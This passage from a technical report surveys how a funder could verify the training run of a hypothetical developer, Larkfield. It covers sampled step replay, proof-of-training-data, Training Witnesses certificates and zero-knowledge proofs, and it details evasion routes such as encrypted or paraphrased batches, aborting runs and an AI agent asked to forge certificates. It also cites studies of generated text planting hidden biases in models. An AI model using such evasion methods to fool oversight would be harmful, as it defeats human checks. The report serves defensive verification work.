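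Repeating 5% of the stretches catches a single false one only 5% of the time. OVIG therefore relies on a deposit that anyone caught cheating loses. The deposit must be larger when the chance of being caught is smaller. In Su and colleagues' example, it was about 490 dollars when the verifier repeated 5% of the run and about 2,400 dollars when it repeated 1%. A funder could similarly require a developer caught cheating to repay the award. That would deter a developer who wants to save computing time, but perhaps not one who expects to earn far more from a forbidden model than the award is worth.

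Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who check each other's work. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with those the developer reports. The verifier then repeats ten randomly chosen 50-step stretches of the developer's run. The tests used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, thousands of times smaller than Larkfield's.

SciCheck caught every run in which the developer had tampered with gradients or corrupted the training data throughout. But when the developer had invented 10% of the run, 31% to 47% of these runs passed, depending on the type of network. The sampling formula predicts that about 35% would pass with ten checks, and that 29 checks would raise the chance of detection to 95%. The gradient statistics didn't help detect the invented parts, because the simulated cheat had copied them from honest training. SciCheck wrongly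 rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one type of network and none for the other two.

Repeating the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. If a developer altered only one stretch, the chance of catching it was between 1.5% and 12%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to pass when repeated.

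They point out two mistakes a funder could easily make. If the verifier announces its draws during training, the developer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest of the run. And if the verifier checks each stretch separately, a developer could submit stretches from one run and the finished model from another. The verifier can prevent this by comparing hashes to confirm that the end of each stretch matches the start of the next, and that the end of the last stretch matches the submitted model.

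### Repeating a run ten years later

Suppose the complaint against Larkfield arrives after ten years. The cluster has gone for scrap, and current computers no longer run the old software. To repeat a stretch at all, a verifier would need:

- the checkpoints at both ends, with the optimizer state and timestamped hashes;
- the batches in their original order, or the data together with the code and seed that determined the order;
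- the training code and all its settings;
- the container, and the versions of the GPU driver and of anything else outside it;
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the run divided its work among them;
- the tolerance, with the measurements behind it.

The small items are the easiest to lose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes an attempt to repeat the training of DataDecide, a set of models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 released the checkpoints without the training settings. The researchers recovered some settings from Ai2's scripts and rebuilt the rest with an old version of the training software, from just before it dropped two of the model sizes they needed. They could test the starting weights before training, but had no such test for the software environment.

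Larkfield's checkpoints and data would probably fit on a single large hard drive. Keeping a working machine is harder, because a container preserves the training software but not the GPU or its driver. The operator could keep a few servers when it scraps the cluster, but they might no longer start when needed.

A verifier could also repeat part of the run on new GPUs and accept results within a tolerance. But setting that tolerance requires measuring how far honest repeats on the new GPUs drift from results on the old ones, which nobody can do once the old ones are gone. Su and colleagues warn that their limits may not hold after a substantial change of hardware.

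The remaining option is to imitate the old GPU in software. Hawkeye, a system from Badash and colleagues, reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. It matched the real chips in all 100,000 random tests, and the developer does not have to change anything during training. But it takes about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. At that rate, a single computer would need about a year and a half to do the multiplications in one of Larkfield's steps. A thousand computers could do them in about half a day, and Badash and colleagues expect that better programming would make Hawkeye faster.

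Hawkeye does not yet cover the other operations in training or the exchange of data between GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes an emulator that reproduced every bit of a complete prediction by Qwen3-4B, but not gradient calculations. Gensyn's software gives the same result on many kinds of machine, so there is no need to imitate old chips. But the library that does this is proprietary, so an archive would need its own copy and permission to adapt it to future computers.

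The checks would be much easier to do while the cluster still exists. Once Larkfield had published the hashes of all its checkpoints, the funder could draw ten stretches at random, and the operator could repeat them on the same GPUs, then sign and timestamp the results. This would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, which the funder should set aside when it makes the award. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes checking during the run itself. A trusted execution environment secretly chooses steps, repeats them and stops the training if the results differ too much. It also keeps a running total of the smaller differences that fall within the tolerance. In either case, the evidence that must be kept for ten years is a short signed report.

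If nobody checked at the time and nobody can repeat the run now, the checkpoints are still useful. A verifier can run each one on the declared data, which needs no gradients and is hardly affected by small rounding differences. The model's error should fall from one checkpoint to the next as recorded in Larkfield's experiment tracker. The first checkpoint should look random, and the last should match the model Larkfield published. It would have been hard for Larkfield to fake a hundred such files before their timestamps without doing a good deal of real training, but passing these checks would not rule out training on additional data. If only the hashes remain, a verifier can do no more than confirm that a surviving copy is the original.

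## Proving which data was used and which was not

Repeating part of a run can show that the declared data lead from one checkpoint to the next. The complaint against Larkfield is about one newspaper archive, and it raises three different claims:

- **Inclusion:** Larkfield trained on a particular item, such as one article.
- **Exclusion:** Larkfield did not train on that item.
- **No undeclared data:** Larkfield trained on nothing outside its list.

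Inclusion is the easiest to prove, because one training step that used the article is enough. Exclusion depends on all 500,000 steps, since the article could be in any of them. To rule out undeclared data, a verifier has to account for every step without knowing what to look for. But once a verifier knows the list of data is complete, they can prove exclusion just by searching it.

A list of hashes does not prove any of these claims by itself. Larkfield could list a dataset it never trained on, or train on the newspaper archive and leave it out, and nothing in the list would reveal the omission. Searching the list for an article's hash is also unreliable, because the hash of a file with 10,000 articles bears no resemblance to the hash of any one article.

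### Evidence from the finished model

The newspaper publisher has no access to Larkfield's records, but it can test the published model. A model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it has not. Tests based on this difference are called membership inference tests.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests are not sound evidence that a model was trained on particular data. A publisher that suspects a model was trained on its articles would have to show how often its test would wrongly flag a model that had never trained on them, and it cannot train such a model to find out. Comparing the articles with newer ones is unreliable because newer articles mention different people and events, which could explain a difference in results. Comparing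 them with unpublished drafts is also unreliable, because the model may have seen the published versions quoted on other websites. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag items that the model never trained on but that closely resemble its training data.

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. The publisher can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, it can put a statistical watermark in its texts before publishing them, or it can plant random markers called canaries. For example, it could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it ranks the billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them in that place. If the model never trained on the article or a copy of it, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank highly, so

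$$\Pr(\text{real number in the top } k) \le \frac{k}{10^9}.$$

A place in the top thousand would then be at most a one-in-a-million accident.

The publisher has to plant the numbers before Larkfield collects the articles, and Larkfield might strip them out. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review about images and video, reports that tests for data use become much less reliable when the owner marked few items or someone has since adapted the model. It also warns that a method can look reliable for one owner but still produce false claims when many owners test the same model. If a test has a false positive rate of one in a thousand and 5,000 publishers use it on Larkfield's model, about five of them will get a false positive.

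A negative result proves very little, because a model can train on an article once and retain no measurable trace of it. Larkfield therefore cannot use the finished model to prove that an article was excluded, and needs evidence from the training run.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgeries that take less computation than honest training. Proof-of-training-data also has to defeat forgeries that take more, because a developer may be willing to use the extra computation to hide forbidden data.

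In their procedure, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The developer has to trust the verifier with all of this.

The first safeguard fixes the order of the data. If the developer could choose the order freely, it might arrange or invent examples that push the weights towards a model it had already trained on something else. The developer therefore has to compute its random seed from the data:

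$$s = H(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_a, r),$$

where $h_1$ to $h_a$ are the hashes of the $a$ data items and $r$ is a short random number that allows several runs on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the items. Changing one word in one item gives a completely different order, so a developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The verifier then needs a cheap way to tell whether each checkpoint followed the data that the transcript places before it. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. For an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define

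$$M(d, W) = \text{average error on held-out text} - \text{error on } d .$$

Held-out text is text the developer kept out of training. The score typically jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$, then declines as training continues.

They tested this on GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, each stretch of data scored highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the steps are smaller.

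Sampling 1% of the data was enough to expose several kinds of forgery. In one, the cheat made up checkpoints by averaging the weights of two real ones, and the usual jumps were missing. In another, the cheat joined the start of one run to the end of another, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. The test could also detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a stretch of the declared data.

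These tests take about 1.3% of the computation of the original run, plus whatever is needed to repeat any suspicious stretches. The verifier measures the model's error on four samples, each 1% the size of the training data, and each measurement takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text ($4 \times 1\% / 3 \approx 1.3\%$).

The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which texts to try. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one stretch of training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code, and the test scores barely changed. However, the weights moved unusually far during that stretch, and rerunning it exposed the addition. A developer could hide the extra movement by skipping some declared data at the same time, though the test for skipped data might then raise suspicion.

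The procedure would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. Choi and colleagues say it "cannot yet detect copyright violations" or hidden backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can fix the order in advance. The procedure would support Larkfield's claim that it used the declared public documents, but could easily miss a few thousand newspaper articles.

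### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step and repeats a random sample of the steps during the run. Liu and Sharma designed it so that readers of research papers could check claims about training without repeating the work. The system produces a certificate, called a witness, that anyone can verify.

For each step, the system does the following:

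1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the step.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from these records, the previous link in the chain and a secret. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range, the system checks the step.
4. To check the step, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state and repeats the step with the declared batch and program. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
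5. It links each record to the previous one by a hash and signs it with a key that it uses only once.

Larkfield would have to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the system will check it. Because the check follows almost immediately on the same machine, there is no need to keep a checkpoint for every step or to allow for differences between types of GPU.

#### A cheap fingerprint of the weights

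The system multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, much narrower matrix $Q$ and hashes the product $\theta Q$, because hashing 14 gigabytes of weights at every step would be slow. This projection reduces each row of weights to a few weighted sums.

If a row has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the projection is $0.6a + 0.8b$, changing either weight alone changes the result. To keep it the same, a cheat has to change both, for instance by adding 4 to $a$ and subtracting 3 from $b$. In general, if the projection keeps $l$ sums for each row, a cheat must change at least $l + 1$ weights in a row to leave its sums unchanged. Changes that escape the projection therefore involve more weights, which makes them easier to find by comparing one random weight.

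A verifier can also use the projection to check a finished model, by multiplying the model's weights by the same $Q$ and looking for the resulting fingerprint in the certificate. A tiny rounding difference changes the projection only slightly, but an ordinary hash would no longer match.

#### Searching the batches

The system hashes each batch as a whole and also computes a short fingerprint for every window of $L$ consecutive tokens. For tokens numbered $t_1$ to $t_L$, the fingerprint is

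$$t_1 a^{L-1} + t_2 a^{L-2} + \cdots + t_L \pmod p,$$

where $a$ is a fixed number and $p$ a large prime. Moving the window along by one token takes only a small correction, so the system can compute these fingerprints quickly.

To test whether an article was included, the publisher converts it into tokens, computes the fingerprints of its windows and searches the certificate for them. Finding no match is meaningful evidence of exclusion only because the certificate covers every step and the random checks make it risky to train on anything other than the recorded batches.

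A developer could also hide data in the program that performs the step. A program that contained the whole newspaper archive could train on the archive regardless of which batch it received. The system therefore extracts a self-contained copy of the program, measures its size and signs it.

These records can be large. Larkfield's run processes about 1.5 trillion tokens. If each window's fingerprint takes 8 bytes, the fingerprints alone would fill 12 terabytes, more than all of Larkfield's checkpoints. Liu and Sharma's scheme sends the certificate to the verifier during training, and the verifier can check it as it arrives and keep a compressed index for searches.

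#### Tests and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. At the largest size, 2.02 billion, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. They measured this on two H100 GPUs while checking 1% of the steps. If the slowdown were the same, Larkfield's main run would need up to 11,400 extra GPU-hours, which its award could cover. But the run would use 256 GPUs, and nobody has tested the system at that scale.

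The researchers also simulated developers who replaced, added or removed training sequences. The system detected almost all of these attacks when they involved enough text to plant a harmful behaviour in a model. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the behaviour of an honestly trained model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint. The check detected every altered model they tried.

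#### The security theorem

Under the theorem, an honest run always passes. A run with $k$ false steps has at most an $\varepsilon^k$ chance of passing, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that a single false step goes undetected. A model that the recorded run did not produce has a negligible chance of being accepted as its product.

Training on a different batch normally changes so many weights that the fingerprint changes too. The system then catches a false step whenever it checks that step, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.99 if it checks 1% of the steps. If the newspaper archive contains a billion tokens and each batch holds 3 million, the archive would fill about 330 steps, and the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.99^{330}$, or about 96%. Repeating one of Larkfield's 5,000-step stretches takes as much computation as all these checks together but has only about a 1% chance of including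 the archive. A single article hidden in one batch would still go undetected 99% of the time.

The guarantee is much weaker for a cheat who changes as few weights as the projection allows. If a cheat can change just 42 weights in a 2-billion-weight model and leave its fingerprint intact, the chance of catching a false step is about one in five billion. The theorem does not rule out teaching a model a newspaper archive with such small changes, though it is hard to see how anyone could do it.

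The theorem also assumes only one attempt per run. Otherwise, a developer could abort whenever the system chose an inconvenient step, and restart. Large runs often crash for innocent reasons, so a funder would need a rule for distinguishing those crashes from deliberate aborts.

#### Who controls the attesting program

All of this depends on the program that computes the fingerprints and signs the records. It runs on the developer's machine, and the developer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. Liu and Sharma put the secret keys in a deliberately obscured program and assume that the developer cannot imitate it, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the certificate. Their formal proof assumes a stronger cryptographic link, which the fast version does not use.

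The assumption is hard to test. Parts of the attesting program share a running Python process with the developer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference as "best-effort". They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit. A funder worried about a forbidden model would want such an audit, or would run the attesting program inside a trusted execution environment on hardware that supports it.

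### Disguised, rewritten and inherited data

If Larkfield wanted to use the archive in a witnessed run, it could record false batches and hope that no check covered them, or record the real batches and disguise their contents. Repeating the training steps would not reveal the disguise, because the model did train on the recorded batches.

Searching the windows finds an article even if its file is falsely labelled "public_documents_07" instead of "newspaper_archive". An ordinary file hash would also reveal the archive, but only if Larkfield had used an exact copy of a file that the publisher could supply.

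Encryption is harder to deal with. A model learns almost nothing from properly encrypted text, so Larkfield would have to decrypt the articles before training on them. If the system takes its fingerprints after decryption, the search works normally. But Larkfield could put the decryption inside the training program and record the encrypted batches. The fingerprints would then match no known text, and repeating the training step would still give the right result. Limiting the program's size would not help, because a decryption routine can be very short. Someone would have to read the program, or open a sample of the recorded batches and investigate any that are unreadable.

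#### Paraphrases

Searching for exact windows fails if Larkfield rewrites the articles. If each window has 50 tokens, changing every fiftieth token is enough to prevent all matches. Translating the articles would also leave almost no matches, and Larkfield builds translation models.

Developers' own filters also miss rewritten text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for problems from two programming tests. They found equivalent versions of 76% of the problems in one test and all of those in the other. None of the standard text-matching methods they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

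They found these versions by using a model to place texts of similar meaning close together, then having an AI judge read the closest pairs. The judge missed about 30% of the matches in one category and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-matching pairs. Processing 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight H100 GPUs. Larkfield's data would come to about 6 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the same search would take roughly 9,000 GPU-hours.

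Faster tools can find text that has been only lightly rewritten. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens, about as much text as Larkfield used, usually in less than 0.3 seconds. It finds phrases even when words have been replaced, added or removed, but it relies on word order, so it could miss a thoroughly rewritten article. It also needs a 21.6-terabyte index built from the text itself. A verifier who has only hashes cannot use either method, so Larkfield would have to keep its data or let the funder search it before deletion.

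Finding a paraphrase does not settle whether Larkfield broke its promise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept" and recommends that definitions also cover where data came from and how developers processed it. The award should therefore state whether "the archive" includes summaries, translations and quotations of its articles.

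#### Text written by another model

Suppose Larkfield uses a different model, one trained on the newspaper archive, to write a million news summaries. The hash of the resulting file would be correct, and a search would find only passages the model had copied word for word. A person reading the file might recognise some of the stories but could not tell where the model had learned them.

Generated text can also carry influences that no reader would notice. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a small OpenAI model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They removed inaccurate paraphrases and references to the animal, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the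 instruction. The effect was nearly as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins, but it was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect using lists of numbers instead of paraphrases. The effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. Larkfield trains all its weights, so this risk is probably small for its main run.

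In either case, Larkfield would need to record which model wrote the text, with what instructions and from what source material, because reading the file is not enough to establish its origin. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the model that generates the data. If Larkfield used a commercial model whose training data are secret, it could provide the instructions and outputs but could not show that the model had never trained on the archive.

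#### Data absorbed through imported weights

If Larkfield started from another company's model, that company might already have trained it on the archive. Every batch in Larkfield's own run could still be free of articles from the archive, and the certificate would be valid. A hash of the starting weights identifies the file but doesn't show what data was used to train the model. The file contains no readable articles, and tests of the model's behaviour have the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues describe.

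Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the starting weights but make no claim about what those weights contain. They assume that inspection would reveal any large amount of hidden information, which is optimistic for a file of 7 billion numbers. Larkfield promised to start from random weights, which a verifier can regenerate from the recorded seed and code. If the seed comes from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, Larkfield cannot pick a convenient seed. A developer that imports weights would need a certificate for every earlier model, back to one that started from random weights.

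## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier needs the developer's checkpoints and batches to repeat part of a run, and needs the training text itself to search for rewritten articles. Larkfield may have good reasons to withhold all of these. Its fifth dataset might contain documents that clients lent in confidence, and the expert the funder appoints might work for a competitor. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larkfield could use one to give the funder cryptographic evidence about the run while keeping its data and weights private.

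### The statement and its commitments

Before training, Larkfield publishes commitments to its dataset and its starting weights. Afterwards it publishes a commitment to the final weights. The proof then establishes the following statement:

> Larkfield knows a dataset and starting weights that match the published commitments, and the declared training procedure turns them into weights that match the final commitment.

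The verifier needs only the commitments, the procedure and the proof. A proof of a true statement always passes, and a developer has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

Zero-knowledge proofs usually leave the training procedure visible. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the procedure is often a trade secret, but the verifier's program has to contain it. Larkfield could use such a proof to hide its documents, but probably not its network design or choice of optimizer.

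### One training step as equations

Take a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $y$ by multiplying an input $x$ by $w$. Suppose $w = 3$, $x = 2$ and the right answer is $y = 10$. The error is the square of the difference, and the step size is 1/8. One training step is then four equations:

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = 2ex, \qquad 8w' = 8w - g.$$

The first equation is the forward pass, which predicts 6. The second gives the difference, −4. The third is the backward pass, which gives a gradient of −16. The last changes the weight to $w' = 5$, with which the model would have predicted 10. The developer proves that it knows seven numbers that satisfy all four equations, and that $w$, $x$, $y$ and $w'$ match the commitments, without revealing any of the seven.

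One of Larkfield's steps takes about $10^{17}$ operations, so its proof has to use shortcuts. Most of these operations belong to matrix multiplications. To check a claimed product $C = AB$, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again, and a wrong entry in $C$ almost always makes the two sides differ. Many proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to 30 rounds of random questions. For functions such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. At the end, the verifier checks only a few values against the commitments, a step called opening a commitment.

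The developer must commit to its numbers before it learns the random questions. It can avoid needing a live verifier by computing the questions from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The proof is then an ordinary file that anyone can check years later, without the original GPUs.

These shortcuts need exact arithmetic, so most systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. The developer first converts the model's fractions to whole numbers. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation, which rounds numbers differently from the one the GPU performed.

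### Folding many steps into one proof

Proving each step separately would leave Larkfield with 500,000 proofs. But checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can also prove that the check was done correctly. The proof for step $t$, $\pi_t$, then shows both that step $t$ correctly turned $\theta_{t-1}$ into $\theta_t$ and that $\pi_{t-1}$ is a valid proof for everything before it, so the last proof covers the whole run.

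*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses folding. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to verify, however many steps the run has. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, but still has to prove every step, so folding saves work only for the verifier.

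### Measured costs

Garg and colleagues published the first practical system in 2023. It covers logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts records into two classes. In a comparison, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took ten minutes to prove the training of a model with about 1,000 weights, after about an hour spent on commitments. Of the figures given here, only these cover a whole training run.

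Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 pictures. Each training step took 22 minutes to prove, though Liang and colleagues give about 15 minutes for the published version. At 22 minutes per step, proving 500,000 steps would take 21 years, and VGG-11 is 700 times smaller than Larkfield's model.

*zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million weights. The difference from Kaizen is hard to interpret because zkDL runs on a GPU, and because an image classifier like VGG-11 uses each weight at many positions in the picture, so the developer has much more arithmetic to prove.

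VeriLoRA has been used on models with up to 13 billion weights, but it only covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains just the added weights. The VeriLoRA paper reports that proving a training step took two to four minutes on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which shares an author, Wang, with the VeriLoRA paper, reports another test on an A100 with 2,048 tokens of text. Proving a step took 327 seconds for the model with 13 billion weights and 253 seconds for one with 7 billion.

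For the smaller model, the reported proof time of 253 seconds is 11,100 times the length of the ordinary step, which would mean that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds. That is too short for the whole model, because the forward pass alone needs about 29 trillion operations, or 0.09 seconds at the A100's peak speed. The timed step therefore probably covered only part of the model. If the proof did too, proving a full step would take longer than 253 seconds.

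Even at 253 seconds for every 2,048 tokens, proving Larkfield's 1.5 trillion tokens would take more than 50 million GPU-hours, over 800 times as many as the main run used. Larkfield also trains all its weights, which is harder to prove than LoRA.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that folds its steps into one certificate. Xia and colleagues list it as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step but give no model size, so it is hard to tell from this figure how the method scales.

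The most recent system, zkLLMPoT, avoids the problem by proving how well a finished model predicts text. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, then proves how well it predicts them. The computation needed does not depend on the length of the training run because the proof does not cover training. For 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They did not time a complete proof, but added up results from separate tests of each type of operation on made-up inputs, with some parts estimated from tests at other sizes.

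Larkfield could use such a proof to show that its model predicts Estonian planning notices well without releasing the weights. The proof would not show whether the model had also trained on the newspaper archive, since a model that had would pass the same test.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the finished model is close to the best possible model for the committed data, which also avoids proving every training step. This links the model to the data more strongly than a test score does, but finding the best possible model is a well-defined problem mainly for simple models such as logistic regression.

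### Where the time goes

No single operation takes up most of the proving time. When Xia and colleagues proved LoRA steps for the model with 7 billion weights, opening commitments took 47% of the time with 64 tokens and 26% with 2,048. The share spent recomputing the model's intermediate values in whole-number arithmetic rose from 4% to 16%. Opening the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds.

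LoRA leaves the main weights unchanged, so the developer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. In full training, such as Larkfield's, all 7 billion weights change at every step, so each step needs a new commitment. Liang and colleagues needed a little over two minutes of GPU time to commit to each billion weights. At that rate, committing to Larkfield's weights after every step would take about 130,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the main run used, not counting the time to generate the proofs.

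Faster software and specialized chips may speed up proofs, but perhaps less than their designers hope. Xia and colleagues made four changes intended to speed up one prover, but the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed it down. They also reviewed twenty hardware designs for speeding up proofs. Only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them image networks rather than language models.

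### The dispute over the largest models

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI development, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving training has an overhead factor of about $5 \times 10^5$. At that rate, proving Larkfield's main run would take 30 billion GPU-hours. They judged the method promising but impractical for the largest models.

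In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang criticize the way earlier systems work. They estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 405 billion weights. They expect a proof of concept within about 36 months.

Their design replaces a proof of the whole run with proofs of randomly chosen parts:

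1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure. The description itself stays private.
2. The developer uses software settings that make the GPUs produce exactly the same bits whenever they repeat a step.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of some intermediate values in every layer and add them to a hash chain. Devices on the network between the servers supply independent hashes of the traffic.
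4. Once the chain is fixed, the verifier reveals a random number that determines which steps and values to check.
5. The developer repeats those calculations and proves that the chosen values match the roots and follow from their inputs.

Earlier researchers had also proved random samples of training steps. What Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add is a proof about the GPU's own arithmetic, including its rounding. This rules out the usual shortcut for matrices, because $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ round differently even when the GPU has made no mistake. Instead, the verifier picks 4,605 entries of each matrix at random, and the developer proves each one. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

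$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of missing every wrong entry is 63%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the other commitments to expose such small changes, but acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

Proving one full step this way would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about 14,000 dollars. For a run of 100,000 steps with a budget of 100 million dollars, the proposal is to prove ten full steps and run 10,600 smaller checks, for about 326,000 dollars in total. Proving every step would cost 1.4 billion dollars, fourteen times the training budget. The two sides therefore disagree less than it appears from their figures, because proving an entire large run is still far too expensive and the low estimate depends on the funder accepting a sample.

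The 2–10% estimate also depends on results that nobody has yet obtained. Its largest part is the overhead of making the GPUs' computations repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this overhead for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, and it rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Longer texts could push the total above 10%. Developers of very large models also usually split each layer among the GPUs in a server. The repeatable settings tested for this reduced the speed at which those GPUs exchange data by at least 64%, and the estimate doesn't include that reduction.

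The researchers assume a rate at which GPUs could produce the proofs, which they say may be optimistic. The greatest risk is in proving the backward pass, which nobody has done for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The first target is a model with only a million weights. If that fails, they would have to redesign the method.

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as Solar Open 2, which use only some of their weights for each token. It also does not cover reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. The network devices cannot observe traffic between GPUs inside the same node, so there is no independent record of that part of the run.

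*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* has a "tentative plan A" of repeating sampled computations on machines cut off from outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as plan B if they mature. This order seems right for a public cluster. The operator already has suitable GPUs, and could repeat a stretch of Larkfield's run on isolated nodes with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to prove it. Larkfield would have to trust the isolation, but its data are already on the operator's disks.

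A funder can still prepare for better proofs. Larkfield's run trains a dense model from random weights on a single cluster, which is the kind of run the design is meant for. Committing to its data and to the weights at each checkpoint would take little effort now, and nobody could do it convincingly in three years.

### What a free proof would leave open

If proofs required no extra compute, Larkfield could prove every training step. The proof would then fail if Larkfield had trained on the newspaper archive without including it in the committed data. Proving a random sample of steps would probably be enough to detect the omission, because the archive would fill hundreds of steps.

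Larkfield could instead include the archive in the committed data, in the file "public_documents_07". Every step would then be computed correctly on committed data, so the proof would pass. Because the proof hides the data, the funder could not open the file and notice the newspaper articles.

The funder could ask for further proofs about the same data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that works in two stages. The developer first proves that the committed model came from training on the committed data. An auditor can later choose any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The newspaper publisher could supply its articles, and Larkfield would have to prove how many passages in its training data match them. Larkfield could still evade a search for exact matches by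 rewriting the articles.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer prove that a public classifier flags less than a set share of the training data. The limit would have to be very low, because a newspaper archive of a billion tokens is only 0.07% of Larkfield's data. A claim that less than 1% of the data was newspaper text would be true even if Larkfield had used the whole archive.

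A better approach is to have someone else vouch for the data. A national archive could publish a commitment to its collection of public documents, and Larkfield could prove that every item it trained on belongs to that collection. If the collection contains no newspaper articles, this would show that Larkfield did not train on the newspaper's articles, without revealing the data to anyone. It would not work for the dataset Larkfield collected itself, because nobody else has committed to its contents.

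For data from the web, Larkfield could use what Allen and colleagues call an oracle, a system that fetches a file from a named website and certifies where it came from. They stress that an oracle cannot establish that the file's contents are correct. If a ministry's website carried a daily press digest, Larkfield could hold a valid certificate that its file came from the ministry even if the file was full of the newspaper's articles.

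## Showing that the record is complete

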